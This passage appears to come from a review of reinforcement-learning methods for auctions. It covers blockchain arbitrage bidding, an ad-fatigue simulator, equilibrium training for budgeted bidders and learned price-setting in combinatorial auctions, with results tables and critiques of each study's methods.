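Seoev and colleagues studied auctions with few bidders on Polygon, a blockchain where people trade digital currencies through several exchanges. Anyone can see trades that are waiting to go through. A large trade may push the price on one exchange out of line with another, and whoever trades immediately afterwards can buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the other. Bots called searchers bid for the right to trade next. Each has about 250 milliseconds to send one sealed bid, the winner pays its bid, and no searcher knows how many others are bidding.

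Over nine months, Seoev and colleagues counted only 17 searchers, with five to eight active in a typical week. They nevertheless used PPO to train a single agent against simulated competition based on past auctions. The agent chooses what share of the possible profit to bid, based on the features of the opportunity and five auctions sampled from the last ten.

The agent's profit was measured as a percentage of what a bidder would earn by knowing the highest rival bid and bidding just above it. If an opportunity is worth 10 and the highest rival bid is 6, that bidder earns almost 4. An agent that bids 7 earns 3, or about 75% as much.

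The agent captured 48.8% of the maximum profit when it was added to past auctions as an extra bidder. A version without the history won more auctions but overpaid, and captured 44.9%. Giving it 16 times as many parameters as the agent with history did not close the gap. Memory of recent competition therefore helped here, whereas agents in several game benchmarks did just as well without memory.

In another version, the training reward included a penalty based on the highest rival bid, which a simulator can supply but a live bidder cannot see. This version earned about 10% less than one trained without the penalty, and its results varied more between training runs, so hidden information does not always help in training.

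The agent earned 43% more than the market's leading searcher when it took the leader's place in past auctions. The second-highest bid is not public in the auctions the leader won, so the researchers assumed it was just below the leader's. Under this assumption nobody could have won those auctions for noticeably less than the leader paid, so the extra profit must come from auctions the leader lost, which the agent won against recorded bids. A real rival that started losing would probably bid more, as Seoev and colleagues acknowledge. They have not reported a live test.

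### When winning lowers the value of the next win

People tire of an ad they see too often, so winning an impression now can make later ones less valuable. Patard and colleagues built a simulated auction environment, DynamAuction, around this effect. A single buyer meets one person about 48 times on average during a campaign of unpredictable length. Two ads shown t time units apart multiply the value of every later ad by

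1 − 0.9e⁻ᵗ

An auction comes up about once per time unit. Showing ads one unit apart cuts the value of all later ads to 67%, while showing them three units apart cuts it only to 96%. The auctions are second-price, but bidding the full value is no longer best because winning has the hidden cost of making later ads less valuable.

The study tested eight kinds of bidder on the same 1,000 campaigns. The table shows the average profit per campaign, with three training runs for each learned policy.

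| Bidder | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Planning, looking 35 time units ahead | 4.33 |
| 0.4 times the estimated value of the ad | 3.68 |
| PPO | 2.97 |
| Estimated value of the ad | 2.83 |
| True value of the ad | 2.82 |
| TD3 | 2.01 |
| Same bid every time | 1.03 |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | 0.71 |

At each auction, the planner simulates 60 possible futures for each of several bids and picks the bid with the highest average profit. PPO, the best of the three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, did only slightly better than bidding the true value and clearly worse than a rule with one tuned parameter. One of the three TD3 runs learned never to bid.

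The comparison favours the planner, however, because the planner simulates the future with an exact copy of the environment, including how people tire of ads and how often rivals bid high. The copy also includes the dates of all past wins, while the learned policies receive only a single number for the person's current fatigue. A real bidder could record its own wins, so a fairer test would have given the learned policies these dates. A real bidder would also have to estimate the market's rules from data, and a planner with a poor model might lose its advantage. The search programs in Pommerman also had exact rules.

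DynamAuction has no budget and only one real bidder, so it leaves out most of what makes AuctionNet hard.

### Computing an equilibrium during training

In *DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026), every bidder learns. Two to four agents, each with a random budget, bid at the same time in each of five rounds. The highest bidder wins the round, pays its bid and scores one point. Each agent sees past bids but knows only its own remaining budget.

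To keep the agents from merely adapting to their training partners, Xie and colleagues train them to imitate a Nash equilibrium. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a batch of games.
2. A shared critic learns to predict the payoffs of different combinations of bids.
3. A solver computes equilibrium strategies from these predictions.
4. Each agent's policy moves towards its equilibrium strategy.

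When four agents each choose from 16 possible bids, every situation has 65,536 combinations of bids. A faster, pairwise version considers only two agents at a time, which takes six tables of 256 combinations, and averages the resulting strategies. With four agents, it took about 40 minutes to complete 200 rounds of training. The exact version, which considers every combination, took about 20 hours to complete 87 rounds, and its critic was no more accurate by then. However, an average of two-player equilibria is not generally an equilibrium of the whole game.

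The experiments measured how accurate the critic was, how much of their budgets the agents spent, how decisive their policies were and how long training took. None of these measurements shows that the agents bid well, and Xie and colleagues did not test them against outside bidders.

High spending may even reflect a flaw in the critic, which learns only the score for the current round, where a win is worth 1 whatever it costs. If an agent has a budget of 10 and its rival has 4, a bid of 5 wins and leaves 5 for later, while a bid of 10 wins and leaves nothing, but the critic gives both bids the same value. The critic also sees everyone's budgets, so the policies learn to imitate strategies based on information they will not have when they bid, a risk that Phan and colleagues illustrated with their noisy tiger game.

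### A seller that learns which prices to post

An auctioneer also lacks information, because it does not know what bidders are willing to pay. This is a particular problem in combinatorial auctions, where bidders want bundles of items, such as radio licences for neighbouring regions. The auctioneer posts a price for each item, bidders say what they would buy, and the process repeats until the prices balance supply and demand. Canada's 2014 auction of mobile phone frequencies took 108 rounds over 22 working days.

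In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) train a policy called FastCombo to choose auction prices. Their example has one item and two bidders, whose values are 2 and 1 with probability 0.25, 4 and 3 with probability 0.35, or 6 and 5 with probability 0.40. A price works if it lies between the two values.

An existing method estimates the bidders' values and picks the price most likely to come close to working immediately. It opens at 5, which works 40% of the time. If nobody wants the item at 5, the auctioneer cannot tell which of the other two cases it faces, so it tries 3 and, if that fails, 1. The auction takes an average of 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.85 rounds.

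FastCombo learned to open at a price of about 3.5, which works only 35% of the time. When it fails, two interested bidders mean that the values are high and none means that they are low, so the price in the second round always works. The auction therefore takes 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.65 rounds on average. The older method also averages 1.65 rounds with a different setting of one parameter, so the example shows that learning can find an informative price but not that learning is necessary to find one.

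The advantage of asking an informative question can be much larger. Paul Tosta and colleagues construct an example with K possible pairs of values in which always choosing the price most likely to work takes (K + 2)/3 rounds on average. A policy that halves the possibilities each time takes at most log₂(K + 1) rounds, rounded up. For K = 1,000, the first policy takes 334 rounds on average and the second takes at most 10.

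FastCombo learns with PPO over whole auctions, so its policy can be rewarded for prices that reveal information. Its network has a memory of earlier responses and links each bidder to the items in that bidder's bundle. As in centralised training, the critic has access to the bidders' private values, but the policy does not.

On a standard set of simulated auctions with ten bidders and twelve items, the savings mostly disappeared. The table compares FastCombo with the older method.

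| Type of auction | Successful, FastCombo | Successful, older method | Rounds, FastCombo | Rounds, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 68.7% | 71.3% | 6.59 | 3.45 |
| Paths | 95.1% | 95.5% | 7.95 | 4.54 |
| Regions | 94.2% | 95.5% | 4.80 | 3.32 |
| Scheduling | 97.6% | 98.4% | 4.64 | 4.86 |

FastCombo needed fewer rounds in only one of the four types, and it found working prices slightly less often in all four. It used 300 to 900 times less computing time to choose prices, at most about 35 milliseconds per auction, but the older method took no more than about half a minute. That saving matters little in an auction like Canada's, which held about five rounds a day.

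The simulated bidders also answer honestly, and the auctioneer knows from the start which bundle each one wants. Real bidders might hide their interest once they understood how the policy works. In the one-item example, if the bidders with values of 6 and 5 agreed to show no interest at 3.5, the auctioneer would conclude that the values were low and post a price of about 1.5 instead of 5.9.
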